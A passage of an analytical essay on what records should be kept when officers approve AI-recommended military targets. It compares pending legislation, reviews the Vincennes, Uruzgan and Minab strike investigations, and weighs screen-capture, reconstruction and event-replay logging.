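| Senate committee, section 1647 | Target selection data and logic, in Liang's summary | Autonomous weapons and military AI used in targeting |

Kelly's bill has the broadest scope. "Artificial intelligence capability" plainly includes software that only gives advice, so the bill would cover Maven. But the duty to keep records is weaker than it looks, because it applies "to the maximum extent practicable" and only to "relevant" data, and the department that would have to keep the records would decide what is practicable and relevant.

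Schiff's bill drops both qualifications. Each system it covers must create and maintain records "sufficiently detailed to enable post-engagement review of compliance". The bill covers semi-autonomous weapons that "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets", and its definition of such weapons includes cueing targets to a human operator, which describes well what a recommending system does. But the system must still be a weapon system, so a supplier of stand-alone planning software could make the same argument as under Directive 3000.09. The bill also requires "secure logging to enable traceability" as part of a review before the military fields a system, but it exempts semi-autonomous weapons that cannot act autonomously from that review. Systems that depend on a human approver would therefore have to keep records, but nobody would have to check their secure logging in advance.

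Both clauses refer to the actions of a "human operator", who may not be the approver. The officer at 10:42 pressed the button personally, but in an operations centre a sergeant may work the software while a colonel gives approval aloud. The sergeant's clicks would then be the only operator actions in the system. Kelly's bill mentions "commanders or operators" when it deals with stopping an attack, but only operators in the record clause. Schiff's bill adds the designated commander, defined as the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the system, but that could be a general who knew nothing about the building.

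"Target selection data" presumably means the data used to select the target. That includes the picture of the trucks but not the picture of the market, which played no part in the selection. Neither bill requires a list of what the approver was not shown.

Neither mentions what the approver's screen showed. Kelly's bill arguably covers this indirectly. It requires records sufficient for a later review of whether people could exercise "ultimate human responsibility", which it defines in terms of "informed human agency". A reviewer can hardly decide whether someone was informed without knowing what they saw. I expect a government lawyer would answer that the requirement concerns the system's design, and that test reports are enough to show compliance.

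Another provision of Schiff's bill comes closest to covering what the display shows. It requires systems to give operators timely feedback on "the quality and sufficiency of the data inputs relied upon". Such feedback might have warned the officer at 10:42 that the picture of the trucks was old. The bill does not expressly require anyone to keep the warning. A stored copy would be strong evidence of carelessness, while proof that no warning appeared would help the officer.

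Beyer's bill relies on a check instead of a record. For five years, a commander or operator would have to verify each target with a second source, or with data that AI did not exclusively generate. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) notes that missile defence is exempt. The check might not have saved the people at the market, because the old picture came from a camera rather than AI, so the officer could arguably have complied by looking at the trucks. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026), a supporter of the bill warned of "rubber-stamp approvals". The bill would require procedures to identify who authorised each use of force, but without a record of the check itself, a reviewer could not tell whether that person had really verified the target.

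Liang's summary of the Senate committee's text mentions records of target selection data and logic, but not operator actions. The committee took substantial portions of Kelly's bill, so the bill's words on operator actions may still be in the text. If they are not, the log would cover the machine's part in choosing the target but not the operator's.

The House version of the defence bill covers decision-support software most explicitly. According to Just Security, its section 1524 would require the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to AI systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about force. The updated policy would have to address auditability and traceability, but the Pentagon would decide what each requires.

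None of these record-keeping provisions had become law by early December 2026. The House passed its defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing that bill with a Senate version that had passed only in committee. In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's spending summary, *Defense, 2027*, still cited the authorisation act by its Senate bill number. Negotiators usually settle a joint text in December or January, so some of this language could still be enacted. The previous year's act is in force, and LawAI, a legal research group, highlights its requirements for a steering committee on advanced AI and a standard way to assess models, but neither requirement creates a duty to record individual approvals.

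### Britain and the United Nations

Britain's published policy is broader than Directive 3000.09 because it covers AI across defence, not only in weapons. Its rulebook, Joint Service Publication 936, requires "appropriate human oversight", as The Cove reports, and a related policy paper refers to "meaningful human control" through human involvement that suits the context. The policy would therefore cover a British version of Maven whether or not it counted as a weapon. But like the directive, it focuses on how teams design, test and document a system. An inspector could use those documents to judge whether the software was fit for use, but would need other evidence to judge the officer who used it.

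A United Nations group of government experts has been discussing autonomous weapons under a treaty on conventional weapons. The guiding principles that states endorsed in 2019 call for accountability within "a responsible chain of human command and control", but do not mention logs. The May 2025 version of the group's later draft, known as the rolling text, describes an autonomous weapon as one that can identify or select a target, and engage it, without human intervention in those tasks. Software that recommends a building to an officer, who then decides, falls outside that description, so any traceability requirements the draft ends up including would not apply to the approval at 10:42.

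### Why armed forces resist fuller records

Secrecy is the most serious objection. A stored screen can reveal how sharp a satellite's pictures are, or that an ally has a source in a particular ministry. The usual reply is that agencies can still keep a secret record if they restrict who may read it. Schiff's bill would make data sources auditable by personnel with the necessary clearance, and Kelly's bill provides for classified briefings to Congress. Restricting access works for the display record, since the approver was already cleared to see the screen. It works less well for an evidence inventory, which would have to list material that the approver was not allowed to know about. A single file containing every such list would be very valuable to a spy. Agencies could keep separate inventories and let a specially cleared reviewer compare them after a strike goes wrong, but the review would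 then depend on each agency's willingness to answer.

The objection about bandwidth is weaker, at least at a headquarters. If each approval produced ten screen images of five megabytes, the 2,000 targets in Iran would have produced 100 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Continuous video of every screen would take far more space. A ship or a forward post with a jammed link could store the images locally and send them later. The objection is stronger for a patrol with a handheld device, because the enemy might capture the device and everything on it.

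Time pressure is a problem for records that require effort from the approver. Software can save a screen without delaying anyone, but a commander with ninety seconds to decide cannot spend thirty of them typing reasons. Recording the voices in the room would capture many of those reasons without extra work, since people in an operations centre explain themselves aloud. The Pentagon could also measure the effect of slower procedures, and Beyer's bill would require it to report how far the new checks had prevented or delayed the use of force. Where approvals come too fast for anyone to examine the targets, a timed record would implicate whoever set the pace as well as the person who kept up with it.

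It is reasonable to fear that a leaked log could lead an enemy to an officer's family or a foreign prosecutor to the officer. Recording a code instead of a name, and having someone else hold the key, would reduce this danger but not remove it. Officers may also be at risk without a log, because they may need one to prove that they never received the picture of the market.

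## What have records shown when force went wrong?

Investigators have sometimes found that records made during a mistaken attack contradict what the people involved believed. After the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an airliner in 1988, the ship's data tapes showed that the aircraft had been climbing, although the ship's crew had reported it descending. After a 2010 air strike in the Afghan province of Uruzgan, chat messages and radio transcripts showed that warnings about children had become weaker as people relayed them to the officer who ordered the attack. The 2026 strike on the school in Minab, Iran, probably left more records than either, but the Pentagon has not published them, and outsiders know about them mostly from anonymous officials.

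### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and military jets. The ship shot it down seven minutes later. The Pentagon estimated that the captain, William Rogers, who approved the shot, had less than four minutes between first treating the aircraft as a possible threat and deciding to fire.

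The Pentagon's first public account described an aircraft outside the civilian air corridor, descending towards the ship. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, could check this because the ship's combat system, Aegis, had stored its radar data on magnetic tape. The tapes showed that the airliner stayed within the corridor and climbed from take-off until the missiles hit it. It was at about 12,000 feet when Rogers fired. The crew remembered hearing a sailor whose job was to pass on information about aircraft call out falling altitudes over their headsets, ending at about 7,800 feet.

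Fogarty's explanation was psychological. The identification supervisor had picked up a transponder code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, because the receiver kept receiving from the area around the airport for about ninety seconds after he selected the airliner on his console. Word spread through the control room that the contact was an F-14. Fogarty thought stress and expectation then led some of the crew to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack they expected, which his report calls "scenario fulfillment". He found that Aegis had worked as designed and that the misidentification began when a person misread a signal, whereas Crootof's account begins with the fighter icon on the ship's display.

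Fogarty did not find Rogers negligent, since Rogers had acted on what his crew told him. Admiral William Crowe, who reviewed the findings as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, agreed that the captain had behaved reasonably in the circumstances, and the Pentagon punished nobody.

Crowe also thought no one could know how much the false report of a descent had mattered. Rogers had other reasons to fire, since the aircraft had come from an airfield that F-14s used, was heading his way, and had not answered radio warnings. But an officer near him called out that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement. This exchange bears on whether he had contrary evidence and disregarded it. Investigators learned of it from witnesses, because the tapes recorded radar data, not conversation.

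Critics of the psychological explanation point to the display. The large screens in front of Rogers showed each aircraft's position and course but not its altitude. Altitude appeared as a number on a small text screen at each console, with no sign of whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. To notice the climb, a sailor had to remember or write down an earlier figure and compare it with the current one. Crowe accepted part of this criticism and recommended more work on the displays.

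The tapes are excellent evidence of where the airliner was but much weaker evidence of how easily the crew could have known it. When an investigator plots the taped altitudes on a graph, the line plainly rises, and it is hard to believe that anyone could have missed the climb. The crew had no graph, only a changing number to read in a dark control room during a gunfight.

The captain of a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, watched the same aircraft and concluded that it was no threat. This makes the mistake on the *Vincennes* look only somewhat worse, because the *Sides* had different equipment and was not in the gunfight.

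Craig Fisher and Bruce Kingma, who study data quality, pointed in 2001 to another possible cause. The *Vincennes* first gave the airliner the track number 4474. When the ships' data link matched this track with the one from the *Sides*, the airliner became 4131, and 4474 passed to a distant American naval aircraft that was descending. A sailor who typed in the old number would have read out that aircraft's falling altitude instead of the airliner's.

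In Fogarty's version the sailor distorted correct figures, while in the track-number version he may have read his screen correctly. The airliner's path is the same in both, so the radar data alone cannot show which is right. A reviewer would need to know which track number the sailor had called up at each moment and what figure the system returned. An interaction trace and a display record are supposed to preserve that kind of detail.

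### Uruzgan, 2010

On 21 February 2010, an American Special Forces team was operating near the village of Khod when three vehicles carrying more than two dozen Afghan civilians came along a road in the area. The approver was the team's commander, an Army captain, who believed they might be Taliban fighters moving to attack him.

The captain depended on a chain of people for information about this target, which no software had recommended. Imagery analysts in Florida watched video from a Predator drone and typed what they saw into a chat room. The drone's crew in Nevada read the messages and spoke by radio to an air controller with the team, and the controller briefed the captain.

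The analysts reported at least one child near the vehicles. The cockpit transcript, which the Los Angeles Times obtained and reported on in 2011, shows that the crew doubted children would be out at that hour and complained that the analysts were quicker to identify children than rifles. When the pilot passed on a count that included two possible children, the controller asked whether that meant teenagers or toddlers. The crew replied that they were more like adolescents, and the controller remarked that a boy of 12 or 13 with a weapon was just as dangerous. A later radio report listed one adolescent in place of the two possible children.

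Helicopters then fired on the convoy. The Afghan cabinet first put the death toll at 27 or more. Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated for the American command in Afghanistan, found that the strike had killed as many as 23 people and wounded 12. The Los Angeles Times later reported an American count of 15 or 16 men killed, while elders from the victims' villages told the newspaper that 23 people had died, including boys aged three and four. Hours of drone video did not establish how many people died or how old the youngest passengers were.

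McHale concluded that the captain lacked a clear understanding of who was in the vehicles, where they were and where they were going. He blamed command posts for failing to analyse the information they had. He called the Predator crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional" and said the crew had "ignored or downplayed" signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. General Stanley McChrystal, the commander in Afghanistan, reprimanded four senior officers, admonished two junior ones and asked the Air Force to look into the crew's conduct.

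McHale could reach this conclusion because the chat and the radio traffic both survived, and only a comparison of the two shows that information was lost. A reviewer who had only the chat would have seen a plain mention of children some time before the strike and might have assumed that the captain ignored it. If only the radio traffic had survived, it would have shown the crew passing on a report of an adolescent, and a reviewer would have had no reason to suspect that the analysts had written anything else.

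The crew had some reason to be sceptical, because figures in drone video are small and blurred and analysts make mistakes. But the crew demanded more certainty about children than about weapons. The transcript is good evidence of this because they said so aloud, long before anyone knew who was in the vehicles.

The records show less about the captain. He seems to have heard about the convoy mainly by word of mouth, and what the controller told him in person is known only from the two men's recollections. He had some contrary evidence, since he had apparently heard about an adolescent, and he could have learned by asking that the vehicles were about twelve kilometres away and heading away from his team. The controller's remark about armed boys suggests that an accurate report might not have stopped the captain, though he did not make that remark and may never have heard it.

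### Minab, 2026

At least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran. AP reports that the research group Airwars estimates between 157 and 168 people died and has identified 123 of them as children. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been part of the base.

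Within two weeks a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible and blamed outdated data. According to The New York Times' *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, people briefed on the inquiry could not yet explain why anyone had used the old information or who had failed to verify it. Nine months later the public still has no official answer, only two sets of press reports that differ on who was at fault.

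In some accounts, the people who needed to know that the building was a school never found out. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, which still listed the site as a naval facility. Staff reviewed the building several more times without correcting the entry. An American official similarly told AP that one analyst had identified the school as much as seven years earlier, but that the people developing targets did not know.

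The database was a known problem. MIDB, the system at the centre of American targeting, dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had pointed out long-standing deficiencies. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the target database.

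The other set of reports comes from CNN. As Common Dreams summarises it, three sources said that senior officers received messages that the intelligence behind the Iranian target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". The targets went onto a strike list anyway, and two of the sources said the reason was "expediency". The New Arab adds that the alerts appeared in the platform staff use to develop targets.

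Yuan (2026) gives more background in a Chinese-language summary of the same CNN report for the news agency Xinhua. Both MIDB and MARS indicated that staff had to update information on Iranian targets before using it. Pentagon leaders were pressing junior officers for targets, so staff first updated the most dangerous mobile ones, such as missile launchers and aircraft. The information on many lower-priority sites, including the school, was still old when the war began.

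In September, Bloomberg published an investigation that drew on officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review of a strike on an Iranian school. According to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), the investigators blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI, although the newsletter's headline mentions only AI. Some staff reportedly expected Maven, an AI system, to flag stale data for them.

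This expectation could excuse an officer or count against them, depending on how Maven handled the warnings in the older databases. If Maven imported the target entries but dropped the warnings, an officer who saw no flag may have concluded that somebody had checked the data. If Maven displayed the warnings, nobody who used it can claim that they expected a warning and didn't get one.

None of this is as well established as what the *Vincennes* tapes recorded. The sources are anonymous, and some may belong to organisations that could be blamed. Many articles about the ignored warnings rely on the same CNN report and the same three people, so the number of articles is a poor guide to how much evidence there is.

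### Different facts, different blame

Both accounts can be true. The Los Angeles Times report is about evidence that the building was a school, while CNN's is about evidence that nobody had recently checked what the building was. An approver could easily have had the warning about old data without hearing that the building was a school.

If only the report about the analyst's note is right, the approver saw an ordinary entry for a naval facility and had no particular reason to doubt it. This is close to the case in which another agency holds the newer picture of the market. Most of the blame then belongs to the people who left the tool unconnected, those who let the replacement database fall behind schedule, and above all those who reviewed the site and left the entry as it was. In a letter to the defence secretary, Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote that the school "continued to be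 revalidated as a legitimate military target". If he is right, several people had a chance to correct the error before any approver saw it.

If CNN's report is also right, ignorance of the school is a much weaker excuse. A commander who knows that the information about a building may be ten years out of date has enough reason to keep the building off the target list, even without the analyst's note. The blame then shifts to the senior officers who received the warnings and went ahead. Their conduct may also be more serious in law. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of the intent, knowledge or recklessness that a war crime requires.

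How damning the warning is depends partly on how specific it was. If almost every Iranian target carried the same notice, it gave commanders no reason to single out Minab, and officers learn to ignore a notice that is always there. Even then, the warning called for a broad response, such as holding back every fixed target that nobody had checked.

Updating the mobile targets first was sensible, because a missile launcher can move or fire. Delaying a strike on a naval base, which cannot move, would often have carried less risk. The decision to leave unchecked fixed sites on the list for the first day is the one that needs defending, and the published reports do not identify who made it.

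They don't identify the approver either. The "senior commanders" who reportedly bypassed the warnings may have sent down a list that looked fully checked, and the officer who approved this target may have known nothing about the messages. If so, this was something like the failure in Uruzgan, because a warning about old data didn't reach the officer who needed it.

### The records that would decide

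The most useful record would show the warning's wording, its date and who received it. An officer would learn less from "All Iranian data requires review" on a login page than from "last verified 2013" beside the coordinates of this building. A delivery record would show that the warning reached an officer's account, but an interaction trace would be needed to show that the officer opened it.

A reviewer would also want the reply. CNN's sources used the word "expediency", which may be their own judgement rather than anything a commander wrote. A message ordering staff to proceed without re-vetting would largely settle the matter. So would evidence that a commander asked for the updates, learned that they would take three weeks and accepted the risk for reasons recorded at the time, though this would reflect better on the commander.

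The history of the database entry could show what "revalidated" meant. Someone may have studied a new picture and mistakenly still seen a naval building, or may have clicked a button to renew an entry that was about to expire without really checking it. A database that stores only the latest review date would not distinguish between the two.

The dates of the images in the target folder matter more than the press coverage suggests. According to Yuan, a satellite image from 2013 shows the school and the base in one compound, but one from 2016 shows a fence between them and a separate school entrance. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the military used imagery seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. Yuan describes the information on the school as ten years out of date. If the folder held a picture from 2013, an approver who opened it would have seen a military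 compound. A picture from 2019 should have shown the fence, which would have given the approver a reason to hesitate.

Newer evidence existed. Images from December 2025 show people apparently playing in the schoolyard, and the title of Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes evidence that anyone could find online. An analyst who spent an afternoon on the site could probably have found it, but it is less reasonable to expect that of a general approving a long list. An evidence inventory would have to show whether any American agency held the December images before the strike, and whether the people developing the target could open them.

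The 2019 note needs the same scrutiny. "Not connected to the target database" means that the note did not appear there automatically, but people who worked on targets may still have had accounts on the other tool. If the access logs show that they could search it and routinely did, the note was within a few clicks, but if they had no accounts, they could not have looked it up there.

The Decoder describes vetting as optional and reports that it remains unclear whether Central Command, which ran the war, requested it for these targets. A former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. If the command requested it, the vetting file should show what the reviewers looked at; otherwise, somebody chose to skip the check most likely to have found the school.

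Some of these records would also help to divide the blame between two organisations. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees MIDB and MARS, and Just Security reported that the preliminary inquiry traced the error to outdated DIA coding of the target. But *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore) reports that Central Command created the coordinates. The agency can plausibly argue that its databases carried warnings, and the command that it was entitled to rely on the agency's data. The text of the warnings is relevant to both arguments.

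Even with all of this, the reviewer would still need a display record to know what the approver had in view.

### The withheld report

The Pentagon's investigation report probably draws on many of these records, but the Pentagon does not appear to have released it by early December 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, ordered the investigation, and a general from outside the command carried it out. In a letter of 13 July, 25 Democratic U.S. senators wrote that Central Command had reportedly received the report in April. They asked for the full report and a public, unclassified version by 20 July.

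In mid-October, Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). The elections took place on 3 November, and the report does not seem to have been published since.

An American official told CNN that the delay arose because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps that needed more examination. This is believable, given how many databases and reviews were involved, but it does not explain why the Pentagon could not publish a partial account. The Navy's findings on the *Vincennes* came out, with deletions, within seven weeks, and McHale's after about three months. AP notes that after a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon took responsibility and gave details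 in less than a month.

The military also left out a step that would have gathered much of the evidence in one place. Analysts normally assess the damage from a strike in three stages. In the third, usually done at the DIA, they review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the first two stages were complete within a week, but that nobody had ordered the third by early July. One of CNN's sources said that this review would not have determined fault, though investigators could have used it as evidence.

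An American official defended omitting the review, saying that the independent investigation replaced it and that people unconnected with the strike should do the work. This argument has some merit, because the DIA runs the databases in question and would have been examining its own failures. But an outside investigator could have used the agency's list of what existed without accepting its opinion of who was to blame, and CNN's source insisted that the review and the investigation could have gone ahead at the same time.

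Cohen also reports that Central Command "locked down" what investigators had learned from interviews, so that only a handful of officers could read it. If that is accurate, officers still choosing targets in Iran could not learn from the mistake at Minab.

President Trump has said that he doesn't think "there can be a conclusive report". That claim is hard to defend on the question of whose missile it was. He first blamed Iran based on an early intelligence assessment that officials dismissed almost at once, according to Lowell in *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*. He could turn out to be partly right if no report can establish what each officer knew, but that would be the case only if the military failed to keep the relevant records. The report is the most likely place to find out whether it did.

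### Where the evidence was

In each of these cases, the evidence does not all fit in one place on the list from the market example. At Minab, the analyst's note and the warnings need separate rows, because an approver could have had one without the other.

| Contrary evidence | Where it was | What it suggests about the approver |
|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes*: the airliner was climbing | On small screens, as a number with no trend; possibly behind a misleading display, if a sailor called up the wrong track | Mixed: the captain relied on false spoken reports, but also heard that it might be a commercial flight |
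| Uruzgan: analysts had seen children | In a chat room, with only a weakened version reaching the captain by radio | Mostly denied evidence |
| Minab: an analyst had noted the change in 2019 | Reportedly in a tool with no link to the target database | Denied evidence, if the target staff could not search the tool |
| Minab: the intelligence was years out of date | Reportedly in database alerts and in messages to senior officers | Carelessness, if the approver was among those who received the warnings |

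## What must a log contain to show what was on the screen?

Even if the Minab investigators recover every file in the target folder, they won't know what the approver saw, because software can display the same data in very different ways. In the market example, an interface could show the newer picture at full size or as a thumbnail. It could crop off the corner where the stalls are, or rank the picture fortieth in a list that displays ten items at a time. A chatbot could replace the picture with the words "vehicles and people in walled compound". If the log stores only the picture's file number, the score and the decision, its entry will be the same in all these cases.

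Software updates make this worse. Suppose the supplier responds to the strike by adding a red banner to any picture more than a month old. An investigator who opens the recommendation a year later will see the banner above the trucks. The officer will seem to have ignored a warning that was not on the screen at 10:42.

Research on digital signatures has a slogan for the same problem, "what you see is what you sign" (WYSIWYS). A digital signature proves that somebody's key approved an exact string of bits. *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, by Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, calls the slogan "intrinsically wrong" because nobody sees bits. The signer sees one of several possible presentations of them, and the person who checks the signature later may see another. Let *S*(*d*) be what the signer's computer displays from a document *d*, and *V*(*d*) what a later checker's computer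 displays. The paper proposes a more exact requirement, that *S*(*d*) ≡ *V*(*d*) for every checker, at any later date and on any machine, where ≡ means "has the same meaning as". One way to get closer to this, described in Scheibelhofer's *What You See Is What You Sign*, is to also sign the stylesheet, the file that controls how the data looks on the page.

To judge carelessness, a reviewer needs to know how large an item was, where it was on the screen and how long it stayed there. On the *Vincennes*, a changing altitude figure had the same meaning as a rising line on a graph but was much easier to miss. Lioy and colleagues don't require identical pictures, because a blurry fax of an order is still the same order. That rule is sensible for contracts but too weak for judging carelessness.

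### Storing a picture of the screen

The most direct method is to copy the screen. The workstation saves an image of everything it sends to the monitors when a recommendation opens, whenever the content changes, and at approval. It stores each image with the time and the recommendation's number. Anyone can look at these images years later without the original software.

The images can still miss things. A warning that appears for two seconds may fall between two captures. If the program copies only its own window, the image will omit a chat box that was covering half the map and anything on a second monitor. Heavy compression can blur the small print. An image also leaves out what the officer could easily have found by scrolling down.

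Video closes the gaps in time, and a camera behind the officer would also record glare, a dead monitor or a colleague's screen. Such footage can yield a good deal of data. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *TSB Recommendation A03-08* (2026) describes a trial that the American aviation regulator, the FAA, began with accident investigators in 2005. They put a video system in a small aircraft and derived more than 50 parameters from its images, equivalent to those on the flight data recorder. The trial also exposed several weaknesses, which the FAA wanted fixed before it required cameras.

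### Redrawing the screen from stored data

The second method is to store what the software used to draw the screen: the exact file behind each item, the settings (window size, zoom, filters, sort order) and the version of the program. To see the screen again, an investigator loads the old files and settings into the old version. The evidence bundle that Bindschaedler and colleagues proposed works roughly like this. With this method, unlike with an image, the investigator can search the material or find out what the officer would have seen after one more click.

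Redrawing the screen accurately requires all the data, software and settings that produced the original. The background map may have come from another company's server, which now sends a newer map. The program may need an operating system that nobody runs any more. If one setting is missing, the software will probably use its default, and a reviewer won't be able to tell from the redrawn screen.

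Investigators had to reconstruct what the cockpit displays had shown after Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the Airbus A330's speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected. The co-pilot in the right-hand seat, who was flying, pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. Search teams recovered the flight recorders almost two years later, and the data recorder held about 1,300 parameters.

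Those parameters included the airspeed on the left-hand display, but normally not the airspeed on the right-hand display, in front of the pilot who was flying. French investigators had to work out the right-hand airspeed from other computers' memories and from automatic maintenance messages. For about 43 seconds after the ice formed, they could establish it only in part.

The investigators had a similar problem with the *flight director*, a pair of crossbars on each pilot's display that indicate how to steer. The bars disappeared and came back several times. The recorder had stored whether the bars were displayed but not their position, so the investigators calculated the position. For one ten-second period, when the system was in a mode set for a climb of 6,000 feet per minute, they could establish only the bar's maximum position. Later the bars indicated a climb while the stall warning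 was sounding, when the crew needed to lower the nose.

The position of the bars matters because a pilot who climbs when the bars indicate a climb has a better excuse than one who climbs against them. The investigators were not sure that the crew had followed the bars. With an image of the panel, they would not have had to calculate what the bars indicated, though they still could not have determined from it whether the crew followed them.

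At 2:10:05 the recorder registered the loss of the right-hand flight director, but the right-hand display had switched to the other computer's instructions and was still showing bars. A less expert reader redrawing the display from this entry could have wrongly left them out. The investigators could correct this because they knew the aircraft's design in detail. An inquiry into a recommending system would need similarly detailed knowledge of that system, probably from the supplier.

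### Replaying what the user did

A third method stores events instead of screens. The log records what the officer did, such as opening the recommendation, enlarging the picture and closing an alert, and anything the system did unprompted, such as displaying a new message. A replay program starts from the same opening screen and repeats each event in order. The files are tiny and also serve as an interaction trace.

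A single event missing from the log can make every later reconstruction of the screen wrong. On Flight 447, the screen for failure messages had room for seven lines. If there were more, a green arrow appeared, and the crew had to deal with the first messages and clear them to see the rest. The investigators had no record of whether anyone cleared a message, so they could reconstruct the screen only by assuming that nobody had. If somebody had, the reconstructions after that point show the wrong messages.

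Infrequent sampling causes similar gaps. Near the end of the flight, the crossbars reappeared for about a second, but the recorder sampled the flight director's mode too rarely to capture which mode it was in. According to the *Manual on Flight Crew-Machine Interface Recordings* (2021), flight data recorders have to store certain switch positions at rates between once a second and once every four seconds. At the slower rate, the nine seconds at 10:42 would contain two or three samples. Office software can avoid these gaps by logging each event when it happens.

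I would use images as the main evidence of what was visible, and stored data and events to explain how it got there. If a replay and an image disagree, the reviewer at least knows that one of them is faulty.

### What aircraft have to record

The French investigators asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations aviation agency, to require passenger flights to carry image recorders that cover the whole instrument panel. They also wanted strict rules to keep the images confidential. Investigators had made many such recommendations over the previous ten years, without real progress.

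ICAO has since adopted something close to this for new designs. Its *Annex 6* (2022) requires a crash-protected recorder on aeroplanes over 27,000 kilograms whose makers applied for type certification from 2023 onwards. The recorder must store at least the last two hours of what the electronic displays showed the crew and which switches the crew operated, and investigators must be able to match this with the cockpit sound. The position of the flight director's bars is now, in effect, a listed data parameter for these aircraft too. The recorder doesn't have to use a camera, but if it does, the picture must leave out the heads and shoulders of seated pilots. This protects their privacy, but nobody can then check where they were looking.

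An operations centre could copy most of this specification. Aviation itself has been slow to apply it, because older designs can fly for decades and countries can opt out of ICAO standards. In March 2026 the Transportation Safety Board of Canada found that no major aviation authority required cockpit image recorders in large passenger aircraft. The board considers the technology mature and attributes the deadlock to worries about privacy, security, cost and misuse. It closed its own 23-year-old recommendation and judged the remaining risk to be low because investigators have other recorded data. That judgement seems right for many crashes, but less so where the dispute is about what a person saw. After an Air India airliner crashed in June 2025, the safety expert Anthony Brickhouse said that cockpit video "would have answered lots of questions" (The Jakarta Post, *Air India crash rekindles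 debate over cockpit video recorders*, 2025).

The FAA's *Investigative Technologies Aviation Rulemaking Committee Interim Report* (2025) proposes legal protections that would keep the images out of criminal and disciplinary cases, to address the fear of misuse. Armed forces and police could not simply adopt those protections for approval logs, because one purpose of the log is to let somebody judge the approver.

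### A screen that misrepresents what the approver is approving

All three methods can accurately record a screen that showed false information. On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, although at least three authorised people had to approve any transfer from the account. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) explain in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* that the signers used a web page from another company, Safe. The attackers got into a Safe developer's computer and altered the page's code so that it worked normally for everyone except Bybit. When Bybit's signers approved what looked like a routine internal transfer, the code had them sign a different instruction that gave the attackers control of the account.

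A stored image of that page would have shown an ordinary transfer, and a reviewer who had only the image might have wondered how the money disappeared. The image is evidence of deception only when compared with the instruction the signers actually signed with their keys. A log for the use of force likewise needs both the coordinates on the approver's screen and those the system sent on after the approval.

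Redrawing the page from Safe's website would also have failed, because somebody removed the malicious code two minutes after the theft, according to Sikder (2025), in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*. The code survived because web browsers keep copies of the code they load. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* reports that Sygnia, a security firm working for Bybit, found the altered file in data stored by the signers' Chrome browsers. The Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, also happened to capture the altered page on 19 February and a clean one after the theft, according to the security company Elastic.

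A log entry reading "interface version 8.1" would have been useless here, since attackers can change the code without changing the version number. The log should contain a hash of the code that ran on the approver's machine, and preferably the code itself.

Accounts of the theft differ on how far to blame the signers. Bybit announced that the attackers had been able to "totally deceive signers". Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that the signers approved the transfer without checking the full details on the separate hardware device that holds their keys and has its own screen. Rivas and colleagues also think the signers trusted the web page and did not check carefully. But their comparison of the real and false requests makes the lapse easier to understand, because the two differed only slightly, in data that people cannot readily interpret. The most important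 difference was an unusual type of operation, but Bybit had made a legitimate transfer of that type in January.

The signers therefore probably had the contrary evidence in front of them, but in a form few people could have used. How harshly to judge them depends on exactly what their devices displayed, which Rivas and colleagues had to infer from the code and from examples of how such devices present a request.

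### A full record for 10:42

Cobbe and colleagues say that what a record should contain depends on the system, the field and the purpose. Brandes notes that they leave the format to later guidance. The record below is for the version of the market example in which the officer asks for newer imagery and does not get it. It includes much more than the four items the AI Act requires for face searches.

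| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Object of the approval | Building 209; coordinates on the screen; coordinates sent onwards |
| Inputs and their dates | Image A, trucks in yard: taken 2 February, loaded 5 February, labelled "2 February" on screen. Database entry "military store": last checked 9 January |
| Software | Recommending model 3.2; interface 8.1, with a hash of the code that ran |
| Score and threshold | 0.87 for "military store"; the system proposes anything above 0.80, a figure the headquarters set on 1 March |
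| Display | Six images covering both monitors, 10:42:06 to 10:42:15 |
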